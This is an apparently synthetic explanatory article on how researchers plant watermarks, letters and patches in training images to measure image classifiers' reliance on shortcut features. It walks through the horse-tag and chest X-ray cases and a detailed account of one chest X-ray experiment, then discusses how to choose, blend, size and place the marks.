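# Measuring shortcut reliance in image classifiers with planted watermarks

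## Why researchers plant a shortcut on purpose

A planted watermark test measures how much an image classifier depends on something in the picture that is unrelated to its task. The experimenter stamps a synthetic mark (a symbol, a patch, some text or a noise pattern) on training images so that the mark tends to appear with one label. After training, the experimenter adds, removes or misplaces the mark in new images and checks whether the model's answers change with it. Researchers got the idea from cases where models had learned to use marks that were in real image collections by accident.

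An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and outputs a label, the name of a category such as "horse" or "pneumonia". Developers collect images with known labels, the training set, and adjust the classifier's internal numbers until its outputs agree with those labels, rather than writing its rule by hand. They then score the finished classifier on other labelled images held back from training, the test set, because it could do well on the training images just by memorising them. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly.

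Suppose a fruit packer wants to separate bruised apples from sound ones and photographs 500 of each. Rejects are mostly carried on grey trays, so 450 of the bruised apples are on grey and 450 of the sound ones are on white. The brown patch on the skin is the core feature, the image content that the task is about. Tray colour is a shortcut feature, which correlates with the label in the training data but isn't reliable in use. A model that used only tray colour would classify 900 of the 1,000 photographs correctly (90%) without any information about bruises.

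### Why an ordinary test set misses the shortcut

Developers usually make a test set by shuffling all their images and setting some aside. If the packer sets aside 200 apple photographs this way, about 180 will show the tray that matches the label, and the tray rule will score 90% again. The problem appears only at a second packing house where every tray is white, because the rule labels every apple there sound. If half of them are bruised, its accuracy is 50%. If the bruises are faint and a model that responds only to skin scores 85% on the ordinary test, the packer will pick the tray rule, even though it is the worse model.

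Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, illustrated the problem with a toy dataset of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. A small neural network easily classified new images of the same kind, but dropped to random guessing when position no longer matched category. The network could also have classified the training images by shape, or by counting white pixels, because the moons were smaller. All three rules do well on test images from the same source, so a high score there doesn't show which one the network uses.

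The same correlation is often also in the validation set, the images developers use to compare candidate models before the final test. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that scores therefore stay high through model selection.

### Horses and hospitals

The best-known accidental shortcut occurred in PASCAL VOC, a widely used public benchmark of photographs in 20 categories. Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, compared two models on its 2007 edition: a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarises the statistics of small patches across the image, and a deep neural network. Their average precision on horses (a measure of how well a model ranks horse pictures above the rest) was nearly equal, at 80.45% for the Fisher vector model and 81.60% for the network.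 Bach and colleagues then computed heatmaps, which estimate how much each region of a picture contributes to the output. The network's heatmap centred on the horse, while the Fisher vector model's was concentrated almost entirely in the bottom left corner, where there was a copyright tag.

*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) reports that the benchmark's images came from an automatic crawl of the photo site Flickr, where horse pictures very often carried a copyright watermark, and that neither the organisers nor the participants noticed this for many years.

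A heatmap is an estimate, and editing the pictures gave stronger evidence. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) cut the tag out of horse images. This weakened the Fisher vector model's decision considerably but barely changed the deep network's. When they added a tag to a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's prediction switched from "car" to "horse". The title refers to Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that appeared to do sums by tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to involuntary changes in the posture and expression of questioners who knew the answer.

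Lapuschkin and colleagues reported that about one-fifth of the horse pictures had the tag, in the lower left corner. Later accounts are not always as accurate. *Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (Müller, Burgert and colleagues, 2023) describes a watermark in the lower right corner of all horse images and a model that recognised horses by it alone. The model could not have recognised the other four-fifths of the pictures this way, because they had no tag. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the model's heatmaps by similarity, they found two clusters centred on the tag, one on the horse and rider, and one on hurdles and other riding equipment. So the model used the tag where there was one and something else where there was none, and a tag on a minority of images was enough to make the model rely on it for those images.

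The other famous accident concerns chest X-rays, and following it takes a second kind of score. Accuracy misleads when one label is rare: if 1.2% of X-rays show pneumonia, a program that labels every patient healthy is 98.8% accurate. Medical studies therefore often report the AUC, short for "area under the curve". Take one positive image (with the disease) and one negative image (without it) at random. The AUC is the chance that the model gives the positive image the higher score s, with ties counting half:

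AUC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

An AUC of 1 means that every positive image scores above every negative one, and 0.5 means that the ordering is no better than chance. An AUC of 0 means that every positive image scores below every negative one, so the scores separate the two classes perfectly but in reverse. A model that had learned nothing useful would get about 0.5, so an AUC near 0 means that something in the images consistently pulls the model towards the wrong answer. Palepu and Beam (2022), in *Self-Supervision on Images and Text Reduces Reliance on Visual Shortcut Features*, measured an AUC of 0.992 when symbols planted on chest X-rays agreed with the diagnosis and 0.012 for the same network when they contradicted it.

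In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York but only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). In a pooled test set from these two, a rule that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, regardless of what the lungs showed, reached an AUC of 0.861. AUC is the share of pairs, each with one pneumonia image and one without, in which the pneumonia image ranks higher, with ties counting half. At those rates, roughly 73% of pairs match a Mount Sinai image with pneumonia against an NIH image without it, and the rule orders all of them correctly. About 25% more are ties because both images come from the same hospital.

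Zech and colleagues trained a network on images from both hospitals, and it scored 0.931 on new images pooled from the two. It scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone, 0.733 on NIH images alone, and 0.815 on images from the third system, in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its score could plausibly be anywhere from 0.745 to 0.885. The network probably got a good part of its pooled score by telling the hospitals apart.

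Popular accounts of the pneumonia network trained by Zech and colleagues also claim more than the evidence shows. Delzer and Bender, for instance, write that it based its predictions on hospital-specific markers rather than on the lungs. But Zech and colleagues saw the marker, a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the X-ray, in the heatmaps of a separate network that they had trained to identify the hospital. That network was right on more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images, and it did not need the token. On average, about 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Nobody established which of these traces the pneumonia network used. It may well have picked up some real signs of disease, given its scores within single hospitals, although scanner differences between departments could also have contributed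 to those scores.

Zech and colleagues took a step toward planting a shortcut when they drew new samples of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and set the pneumonia rate at each hospital while keeping the overall rate at about 5%. When the two rates were equal, the AUC was 0.739 on new images from the same hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and fell to 0.641 on images from Indiana. The researchers could control how strongly the hospital predicted the label, but not which visible trace of the hospital the network would use.

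### Supplying the known answer

Researchers keep finding natural shortcuts. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) describes one in the ImageNet collection, where "carton" pictures carry Chinese-character watermarks. In *Seeing Why* (2026), heatmaps of a quantum image classifier placed the evidence for "leopard" along the top edge of the picture, and the leopard photographs had a dark top row. Blanking a two-pixel border cut the model's accuracy on leopards to 10%.

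Such cases are useful warnings, but they are poor tests of detection methods because nobody knows in advance which features the model uses. If a new method flags the lower left corner of some images, that is a correct detection if the model depends on that corner and a false alarm if it doesn't. If the method flags nothing, it may have missed a shortcut, or there may have been none to find. Researchers can't tell whether the method is right without independent knowledge of the model.

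Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs: one with a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, one with the watermark on half of each, and one with no watermark. They then ran five heatmap methods on watermarked test images. All five assigned raised importance to the watermark in all three groups of networks, including those trained without watermarks. A heatmap that highlights a tag is therefore weak evidence that a model relies on it, though the horse case still holds because of the cutting and pasting. Clark and colleagues could recognise the false alarms only because they had placed the watermarks themselves and knew which networks could have learned from them.

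Researchers who plant a mark know which images carry it, but they still need to check whether the model learned to use it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, pasted a hospital tag on hand X-rays of children before puberty and trained a model to estimate bone age. They then added the tag to untagged images that the model had put in other age classes, and counted how many moved to the pre-puberty class. They treated a model as dependent on a planted signal only if that share exceeded 85%, and as normal only if it stayed below 10% for every signal they tested.

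Researchers who plant a shortcut know the model's fault, so they can use the model to grade explanation methods. In one study, 200 participants rated whether they would recommend dog-breed classifiers for use. Participants who had no advance warning of possible shortcuts, as happens with natural shortcuts, did not conclusively reject the faulty models, whichever explanation method they saw.

The basic procedure has four steps.

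1. Choose a mark that has no bearing on the task, and stamp it on training images so that it goes with one label more often than with the others.
2. Train the model on these images in the usual way. A careful experimenter also trains a clean-trained control, a model of the same kind that never sees the mark in training.
3. Make several copies of the same test images. In the shortcut test set the mark agrees with the label, in the adversarial test set it points to the wrong label, and in the clean test set there is no mark.
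4. Score the model on every copy and compare the results.

Because the pictures are otherwise identical, a gap between the scores must come from the mark. Part of the gap may arise because the mark covers something useful, which is one reason for the control. The size of the gap shows the model's reliance on the mark, meaning how much its output changes with the mark while the content stays fixed.

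Complete reliance on a shortcut is easy to recognise. In *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, Hinns and Martens (2025) planted watermarks on zebra images in a horse-or-zebra task. One of their networks reached 100% accuracy on watermarked test images and 50% on clean ones because it labelled every image with a watermark "zebra" and every image without one "horse".

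Most results are less stark. Clark and colleagues trained networks to tell cats from dogs on images where the watermark appeared mostly on dogs. These networks had an AUC of 0.92 on test images with the same pattern of marks, 0.86 on clean images, and 0.79 on a decorrelated test set, where the mark appeared equally often on cats and dogs. Networks trained and tested without any watermark scored 0.90, so on ordinary same-source tests the networks with the shortcut looked slightly better than those without it.

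## A complete run: five symbols on chest X-rays

Palepu and Beam carried out all four steps on chest X-rays in 2022, scoring eight models on clean, shortcut and adversarial versions of the same test images. They wanted to know whether a network that learns from radiologists' reports depends less on shortcuts than one that learns from labels alone. Radiologists may mention an enlarged heart or a catheter in a report, but never a symbol that an experimenter has stamped on the image, so Palepu and Beam expected a network trained to match images with reports to ignore such symbols.

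### The X-rays and their letters

The training images came from MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a public collection from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2019), in *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*, count 377,110 images from 227,827 examinations. Palepu and Beam give its size as 227,835 images, but that is the number of reports. Two programs produced the labels by searching each report for mentions of a finding and checking whether the radiologist had affirmed it, denied it or been unsure.

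For the later stages they used CheXpert, a similar collection from a different hospital, Stanford. They drew 2,235 X-rays, 1% of its training images, for fine-tuning (a second, shorter round of training) and another 447 to monitor progress. The test set was 234 images from 200 patients. *Structured dataset documentation* (Garbin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2021) lists these images as CheXpert's public validation set, which three radiologists labelled by majority vote from the images themselves. The test labels are therefore more trustworthy than the training labels.

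The experiment covered five findings, each with its own letter.

| Finding | What it is | Letter | Positive test images (of 234) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | partly collapsed lung tissue | A | 80 |
| Cardiomegaly | enlarged heart | C | 68 |
| Consolidation | air spaces filled with fluid or other material | N | 33 |
| Edema | excess fluid in the lungs | E | 45 |
| Pleural effusion | fluid around the lungs | P | 67 |

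Each training image had a 0.9 probability of being selected for marking. A selected image had a 0.9 probability of receiving "correct" marks, the letters of all the findings the patient had. Otherwise it received "incorrect" marks, the letters of all the findings the patient did not have. An X-ray that showed only an enlarged heart would therefore carry a C (81% of the time), the letters A, N, E and P (9%), or nothing (10%).

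If an X-ray shows none of the five findings, correct marking adds no letters, so the image looks just like an unmarked one, while incorrect marking adds all five. About a third of the MIMIC examinations have the label "no finding", so most training images without letters probably showed none of the five findings. If a program misread a report and assigned the wrong label, a correct mark still matched that label but the lungs did not, so in such cases the letters were a better guide to the training labels than the anatomy was.

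For testing, Palepu and Beam made two altered copies of the test set for each finding. In the shortcut copy for atelectasis, all 80 positive images have an A and the 154 negative images have no symbol. The adversarial copy reverses this, with the A only on the negative images. The AUC compares each positive image with each negative one, so in both copies exactly one image in each pair has the letter.

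### One network, two ways to train it

All the models used a ResNet-50, a standard image network with 50 layers. In the supervised version, which Palepu and Beam call the CNN (for convolutional neural network), it had five outputs, one probability p for each finding. With a label y of 1 for present and 0 for absent, training lowered the sum over the five findings of

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

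This penalty depends on nothing but five yes-or-no labels. Any visual feature that helps to predict them lowers it, including a stamped letter.

The other version followed CLIP, short for contrastive language-image pretraining. Here the ResNet turned each picture into a list of 128 numbers, and a language network that other researchers had already trained on radiology reports turned each report into a list of the same length. Training adjusted the whole image network, but only the last layer of the language network. It worked on batches of 32 pictures with their 32 reports. Let s(i, j) be the cosine similarity between picture i and report j, which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In its basic form, the penalty for picture i is

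L(i) = −log [ exp s(i, i) / Σⱼ exp s(i, j) ]

The loss is small when the picture is much more similar to its own report than to the other 31. Training also used two randomly cropped, flipped and blurred copies of every picture, with a further penalty that made their representations more similar.

This formula uses no labels, which is why researchers call the method self-supervised. The letters could still help the network match X-rays to reports, because an X-ray with a P on it is more likely than others to belong to a report that mentions pleural effusion. But in CLIP training the letters compete with more features. A report also describes catheters, the shape of the heart and much else, and the network needs all of that to pick the right report out of 32.

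A CLIP model has no outputs for the five findings, so for each finding the researchers took 50 MIMIC reports that were positive for that finding alone, averaged the lists of numbers the model produced for them, and scored every X-ray by its similarity to the average. This is called zero-shot classification because the model isn't trained on the classes. The similarities can be used to compute an AUC even though they aren't probabilities, because an AUC depends only on how the X-rays are ranked.

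They trained each version once on the original MIMIC images and once on the marked ones, which gave four models. After scoring these, they fine-tuned all four on the 2,235 clean CheXpert images, for 100 passes at a tenth of the earlier learning rate, and scored them again. For the fine-tuning, they kept the CNNs' output layers but replaced the CLIP models' language network with a new five-output layer, so that all four models had the same structure.

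### The scores

These are the AUCs, averaged over the five findings.

| Model | Clean | Shortcut | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN, clean-trained | 0.866 | 0.866 | 0.865 |
| the same, fine-tuned | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.866 |
| CNN, trained with letters | 0.872 | 1.000 | 0.001 |
| the same, fine-tuned | 0.814 | 0.992 | 0.012 |
| CLIP, clean-trained (zero-shot) | 0.749 | 0.765 | 0.737 |
| the same, fine-tuned | 0.812 | 0.807 | 0.819 |
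| CLIP, trained with letters (zero-shot) | 0.686 | 0.946 | 0.165 |
| the same, fine-tuned | 0.804 | 0.897 | 0.648 |

The clean-trained CNN is the control, and its score hardly changes. The letters therefore don't hide anything this network uses, and the other CNN's collapse must come from what it learned in training. The zero-shot control varies a little more. On consolidation, its AUC was 0.776 on clean images, 0.818 on the shortcut set and 0.752 on the adversarial set, although it had not been trained on planted letters. Its training images probably contained other writing. Johnson and colleagues note that many hospital X-rays carry text, such as a label for the side of the body, and that their software removed only dates and patient identifiers. Whatever the cause, a gap of a few hundredths in a model trained on marked images would be weak evidence of a learned shortcut here.

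The gaps in the CNN trained with letters are far larger. On cardiomegaly its adversarial AUC was 0.000 to three decimals, which means it correctly ranked at most five or so of the 68 × 166 = 11,288 pairs of a positive and a negative image. In each pair, one image shows the enlarged heart and the other has the letter C. In almost every pair, the letter must have raised the network's output by more than the difference between the two hearts did. Even an ideal classifier would give the letters some weight after this training, because they did predict the findings, but this network's scores depended very little on the anatomy once a letter was present.

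### A normal score on clean images

On clean images the same CNN scored 0.872, slightly better than the control's 0.866, but a difference of 0.006 means nothing with only 234 images. *CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) reports an AUC of 0.828 for cardiomegaly on 200 patients, with a confidence interval from 0.769 to 0.888. An average over five findings is steadier than that, and both CNNs were tested on the same images, but 0.006 is still too small to separate them. A hospital that tested the two networks on its own unmarked X-rays would have had no reason to prefer the control.

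The network did so well because it had learned the anatomy too. A tenth of its training images were unmarked, and it could classify those only from the lungs and heart. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the same thing on Waterbirds, a benchmark of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. When 95% of the training birds had the matching background, a network's accuracy was 73.8% on its worst combination of bird and background. On plain grey backgrounds, the same network's worst-case accuracy rose to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. It had learned to recognise the birds nearly as well as a network trained without misleading backgrounds, but it still relied on the background when there was one.

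A second effect may not have shown up in the AUC. Most training images without a letter showed none of the five findings, so the network could have learned to lower all its probabilities when there was no letter. A uniform drop wouldn't change the order of the images, so the AUC would stay the same, but a clinic that used a fixed threshold to call images positive would miss more disease.

Scores on clean images fell in other rows of the table, but those falls are not evidence of the shortcut. Fine-tuning lowered the average AUC of the CNN trained with letters from 0.872 to 0.814, mostly because its AUC on atelectasis fell from 0.867 to 0.638. The clean-trained CLIP model, which was trained without planted letters, had a similar AUC on atelectasis after fine-tuning, 0.642. Palepu and Beam don't explain this weakness. They describe their fine-tuned CLIP models as comparable to the CNNs or slightly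 better. In the clean-trained pair, that is true for cardiomegaly and consolidation but not for the average AUC, which was 0.812 for the CLIP model and 0.867 for the CNN.

### Where CLIP's advantage came from

The paper's title credits training on images and text with reducing reliance on shortcuts, and the last row of the table seems to support this. After fine-tuning, the adversarial AUC was 0.648 for the CLIP model and 0.012 for the CNN.

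Before fine-tuning, the CLIP model trained with letters scored 0.946 on the shortcut set and 0.165 on the adversarial set. Its adversarial AUC was well below 0.5 on all five findings, ranging from 0.036 for consolidation to 0.356 for cardiomegaly, so it had learned the letters and mostly relied on them. The gap between its shortcut and adversarial scores was 0.781, compared with 0.999 for the CNN. After fine-tuning on clean images, the gaps were 0.249 for CLIP and 0.980 for the CNN. CLIP's gap was 0.22 smaller than the CNN's when training on reports finished and 0.73 smaller after fine-tuning, so most of its advantage appeared during fine-tuning.

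The CNN may be the more "stubborn" model, as Palepu and Beam conclude, but the two models started fine-tuning with different output layers. The CNN's output layer still had the weights that had turned letters into diagnoses. None of the 2,235 X-rays had a planted letter, so fine-tuning never penalized the CNN for responding to one. The CLIP model started with a new output layer, which was unlikely to learn to connect letters to any diagnosis because the images had no planted letters.

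Other work suggests that replacing the output layer can make a large difference. Kirichenko and colleagues took networks that followed a misleading feature and retrained only the last layer, on a small set of images in which that feature no longer went with the label. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) repeated this on Waterbirds in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, and accuracy on waterbirds over land rose from 72.86% to 92.55%. They also tried it on photographs of skin lesions, where a coloured patch appeared in 46% of the benign training images and none of the malignant ones. Accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch rose from 64.38% to 85.84%, but heatmaps still showed some attention to the patches, and some of the units that the new layer relied on responded to both lesion and patch. The CLIP model's improvement is also large but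 incomplete.

The parallel is loose, because these researchers retrained on images that still contained the misleading feature, in balanced proportions, while Palepu and Beam used images without it. Giving the CNN trained with letters a new output layer too, and fine-tuning it on the same X-rays, would be a useful check. Without it, we can't separate the effect of learning from reports from the effect of replacing the layer. The experiment does show that the complete CLIP procedure, including the new layer, produced a model much less dependent on the letters than the complete CNN procedure did.

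### Heatmaps that hardly changed

Palepu and Beam also looked for the letters in heatmaps, which they made with integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). It begins with a baseline image x′, here a completely black picture, and fades it gradually into the real image x. At each stage it measures how sensitive the model's output F is to each pixel, and it adds up the results. The share of pixel i is

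(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

where α runs from 0 (black) to 1 (the real image). To reduce speckle, they averaged the maps of several noisy copies of each X-ray.

In Palepu and Beam's example for atelectasis, the map from the CNN trained with letters concentrated on the letter whenever there was one. They then measured how similar the maps were across all the test images, using the cosine similarity between pixels. They compared the clean-trained and letter-trained models' maps of the same X-ray, and the same model's maps of an X-ray with and without letters. The CNN maps differed a lot in both comparisons, while the CLIP maps were much more alike. Palepu and Beam took this as a sign that the two CLIP models were functionally similar and that CLIP training had kept the image network relatively robust.

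The scores contradict that reading. Before fine-tuning, when the researchers made the maps, the adversarial AUC was 0.165 for the CLIP model trained with letters and 0.737 for the clean-trained one, so the two models were not functionally similar. Similar maps also don't prove that two networks behave alike. Integrated gradients guarantee only that networks with identical outputs have identical maps, which means that different maps prove the networks differ. Similar maps are especially weak evidence when a letter covers few pixels and the comparison is over the whole picture. Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps highlighted a watermark even in networks that had never trained with one. Here, the maps barely changed in a model whose ranking of patients depended heavily on the mark.

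### How often the best model failed

Palepu and Beam acknowledge that, even after fine-tuning, the CLIP model was "still somewhat ineffective on adversarial examples, failing almost half of the time." The table supports a milder statement. An AUC of 0.648 means that the model ranked about 35% of pairs wrongly, if there were few ties. "Almost half" fits atelectasis, where the AUC was 0.567 and the model ranked about 43% of pairs wrongly. For edema the share was 28%.

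The letters caused only some of those errors. On clean images the same model had an AUC of 0.804, so it misranked about 20% of pairs even without the letters. The adversarial letters added roughly 16 percentage points. These shares of pairs don't translate directly into a share of patients misdiagnosed, which would depend on the threshold a clinic chose.

The researchers also acknowledge that their letters were more strongly associated with the findings than a shortcut would be in a typical dataset. They chose the strong association to make shortcut use easy to see and manipulate, and they expected the results to carry over to weaker ones, but they did not test this. They also left for further work the question of whether the features that the CLIP model used in place of the letters were clinically relevant. They trained each model only once, so the variation in scores between runs is unknown,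 and the consolidation scores are based on 33 positive images.

They call the method "not a complete solution", and later tests on real X-rays support this. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) examined six CLIP-based models and found that five were better at detecting collapsed lungs when the picture showed a chest drain, the tube that treats the condition. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) found signs of shortcut use inside one of the same six models.

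## Choosing the mark

A small gap between the shortcut and adversarial scores can mean either that a model relies on the core feature or that it can't detect the mark. Palepu and Beam didn't face this ambiguity because their CNN's predictions depended almost entirely on the letters they used as marks. A new mark has to be easy to detect. But a large, solid mark may hide the core feature, and a mark that appeared in the model's earlier training data may affect its predictions before it is trained on the watermarked images.

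### Symbols, patches, text and noise

Symbols such as letters are small, people can check them by eye, and an experimenter can make a different one for each label. But similar shapes may already be in the images. Hospital X-rays often have a letter marking the side of the body, so L and R would be bad choices there.

A patch is a plain block of colour. It is the easiest mark to make, and a model can find it without recognising any shape. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) put a coloured square in the upper left corner of their pictures to imitate the markers and border artefacts on photographs of skin lesions. However, a solid patch erases the part of the picture it covers, and it is so conspicuous that a strong effect is only weak evidence that a model would rely on subtler cues.

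Text looks most like the copyright notices and web addresses on real photographs. The problem specific to text is that some models respond to what the words mean.

Diffuse patterns cover the whole picture and imitate differences between scanners or cameras. Evtimov, Covert and colleagues (2021), in *Disrupting Model Training with Adversarial Shortcuts*, wanted to stop strangers from training on published photographs, so they added patterns that would draw a network away from the content. For one pattern, they picked random positions for each class and set the colour values there to the maximum. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten categories, with a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network. The network's accuracy on clean test images was more than 70% after normal training, but at most 40% after training on pictures with about 22 of the 3,072 colour values changed.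 For another pattern, they made each of 32 overlapping squares per class 10% darker or lighter, and accuracy fell below 40%.

Diffuse patterns can be very strong cues even though people hardly notice them, so people can also easily miss a failure in the stamping. These patterns are also hard to separate from the content. Dembinsky and colleagues point out that masking everything except the object removes a corner patch but not a colour cast, because the cast also covers the object.

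### Opacity

Evtimov and colleagues also stamped visible watermarks on their pictures, with a blending formula that works for any white mark:

x' = αM + (1−α)M·x + (1−M)·x

Here x is the original brightness of a pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and x' is its new brightness. M is the mask, which is 1 where the mark has a stroke and 0 everywhere else. The opacity α runs from 0, which leaves the picture unchanged, to 1, which makes the strokes solid white. The term αM adds white under the strokes, (1−α)M·x keeps part of the original brightness there, and (1−M)·x copies the rest of the picture.

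Take a dark pixel with x = 0.2 under a stroke, and let α = 0.5:

x' = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 × 0.2 + 0 × 0.2 = 0.6

On the usual scale from 0 to 255, the pixel goes from 51 to 153. Next to the stroke, M is 0, so a pixel that starts at 51 stays at 51.

Under a stroke, the formula simplifies to x' − x = α(1−x), so the change depends on how dark the picture was. The pixel at 0.2 gained 0.4, but a pixel at 0.9 would gain only 0.05. A half-transparent white mark therefore almost disappears on snow, a pale sky or bone in an X-ray. A dark outline solves this, as does a coloured mark, for which the added term αM becomes αMc, where c is the colour.

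The formula also shows how much contrast the content under the mark loses. Two neighbouring pixels under the mark that differed by d now differ by (1−α)d, so the content keeps half its contrast at α = 0.5 and none at α = 1.

Half opacity is enough to create a strong shortcut, at least when the mark always matches the class. Evtimov and colleagues wrote each picture's class number on it in handwritten digits at α = 0.5. They drew the digits afresh for every picture, so two aeroplanes (class 0) usually had different zeros. Accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell below 40%. On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, it fell from more than 50% to less than 30%. But every training picture carried the correct number, so the network could fit its training data without learning much about the objects. Palepu and Beam left a tenth of their X-rays unmarked, and their CNN kept a normal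 score on clean images.

### Size and availability

Two features can predict a label equally well and still have different effects on a model. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label in training, from its availability, or how easily a model can extract it from the input. To test whether size affects availability, they made pictures containing only a circle and a square.

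Each picture contained a square and a circle, and the colour of each shape predicted the label. The square was the core feature, with a colour that was right 90% of the time, and the circle was the shortcut. The researchers placed the shapes at random, without overlap, in a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. They made the circle one to five times the basic area of 400 pixels, which is 0.8% of the picture. They then trained a ResNet-18 from scratch.

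When both colours predicted the label equally well, the network's over-reliance on the circle grew with the circle's size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network relied more on the circle even if its colour predicted the label less well than the square's did. That circle covers only about 3% of the picture, so a mark can outweigh the content without being large. It may only need to be larger than the visible sign of the core feature.

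Hermann and colleagues also derived a rule for a simplified network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, a common type that outputs zero for negative inputs. Let a be the availability of a feature, and let μ measure its predictivity ρ through ρ = Φ(μ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The network is then more sensitive to the shortcut than to the core feature when

a(shortcut) × μ(shortcut) > a(core) × μ(core)

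A core feature that is right 90% of the time has μ = 1.28. If the shortcut is four times as available, it needs only μ = 0.32, or being right about 63% of the time. In a network without such nonlinear units, availability made no difference. The rule is a rough guide for stamped marks, because a measures a feature's strength in the input, not its area in pixels.

A mark's colour and detail matter as well as its size. On Waterbirds, a dataset of bird pictures with land and water backgrounds, the researchers found that networks relied more on the bird when it was larger, and also when the background lost its colour or fine detail or was covered with noise. An experimenter can therefore weaken a mark by blurring it or making it grey.

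But blurring doesn't reliably remove the shortcut. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports experiments with synthetic pictures and with textures laid over CIFAR-10 photographs. Models often learned a degraded cue when it still predicted the label.

### Are watermarks a weak shortcut?

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MiMu*, compared watermarks with backgrounds on ImageNet-9, a set of photographs in nine broad categories. They trained one model on objects alone, one on objects with their natural backgrounds, one on objects with a watermark specific to their class, and two on combinations of backgrounds and watermarks. They tested the models on pictures with random backgrounds, watermarks from other classes, or both. The model trained with backgrounds did worst and the one trained with watermarks did better, so Zhao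 and colleagues call backgrounds a strong shortcut and watermarks a weak one. The models trained on both scored between these two.

The ranking probably depends heavily on how Zhao and colleagues made the watermarks. Each class had its own word, such as "Copyright", "Respect" or "Protect", but the font, size, colour and position varied from picture to picture. To use the mark, a model had to tell "Respect" from "Protect" in any style and position, whereas the background filled most of the frame. Zhao and colleagues write that a watermark's style, meaning and place will affect how far models rely on it. Their later results don't fit a simple ranking either. A large transformer trained on the photographs with watermarks scored 98.0% on ordinary test images, 77.1% on the set with random backgrounds and 73.6% on the set with random watermarks.

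Dembinsky and colleagues got nearly the opposite order with simpler marks. They pasted pictures of clothing onto CIFAR-10 photographs and made one of three cues match the clothing label in 50%, 80% or 95% of training images: the coloured corner square, the category of the background photograph, or a colour cast over the whole picture. They then tested a ResNet-18 on images with random cues. As the match became stronger, accuracy fell most for the square and the colour cast. The network needed only to detect a colour to use the square, but had to recognise objects such as trucks and frogs to use the background, even though the background was far larger.

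Watermarks made of changeable words are weak shortcuts, but a plain square in a fixed corner is not. An experimenter testing whether a training method resists shortcuts should try at least one mark of each kind.

### A fixed or a random place

A mark in a fixed position is easy to learn and check, and the experimenter can keep it away from the core feature. Many natural shortcuts also have a fixed position, such as the copyright tag in the lower left corner of the horse pictures. But the model may learn a rule about a few pixels in one corner, and the result may not carry over to marks whose position varies. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier synthetic data because its fixed sizes and positions lack the variety of real pictures.

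Random placement is closer to that variety, but some marks will land on the core feature. The mark also becomes harder to learn, so a small gap between scores is harder to interpret. A reasonable compromise is to vary the position within areas that never contain the core feature, such as the outer margin.

The experimenter should use the same rule for placing the mark in training and testing. A network that learned a mark in the lower left corner may not respond to it in the upper right, and the test would then make the network look more robust than it is.

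### One mark per class, or a mark for one class only

Marking a single class is simple and resembles the horse case. Suppose an experimenter puts a coloured square on most of the dog pictures in CIFAR-10 and on no others. A model that relies on the square will tend to label a ship with a square as a dog, and it may miss dogs without one.

Those missed dogs are a drawback of this design. The absence of the mark is evidence against "dog", just as the absence of letters was evidence in the X-rays. A clean picture is therefore not neutral, and a lower score on the clean test set may be part of the shortcut's effect. The test is also incomplete, because the mark can push pictures towards only one class.

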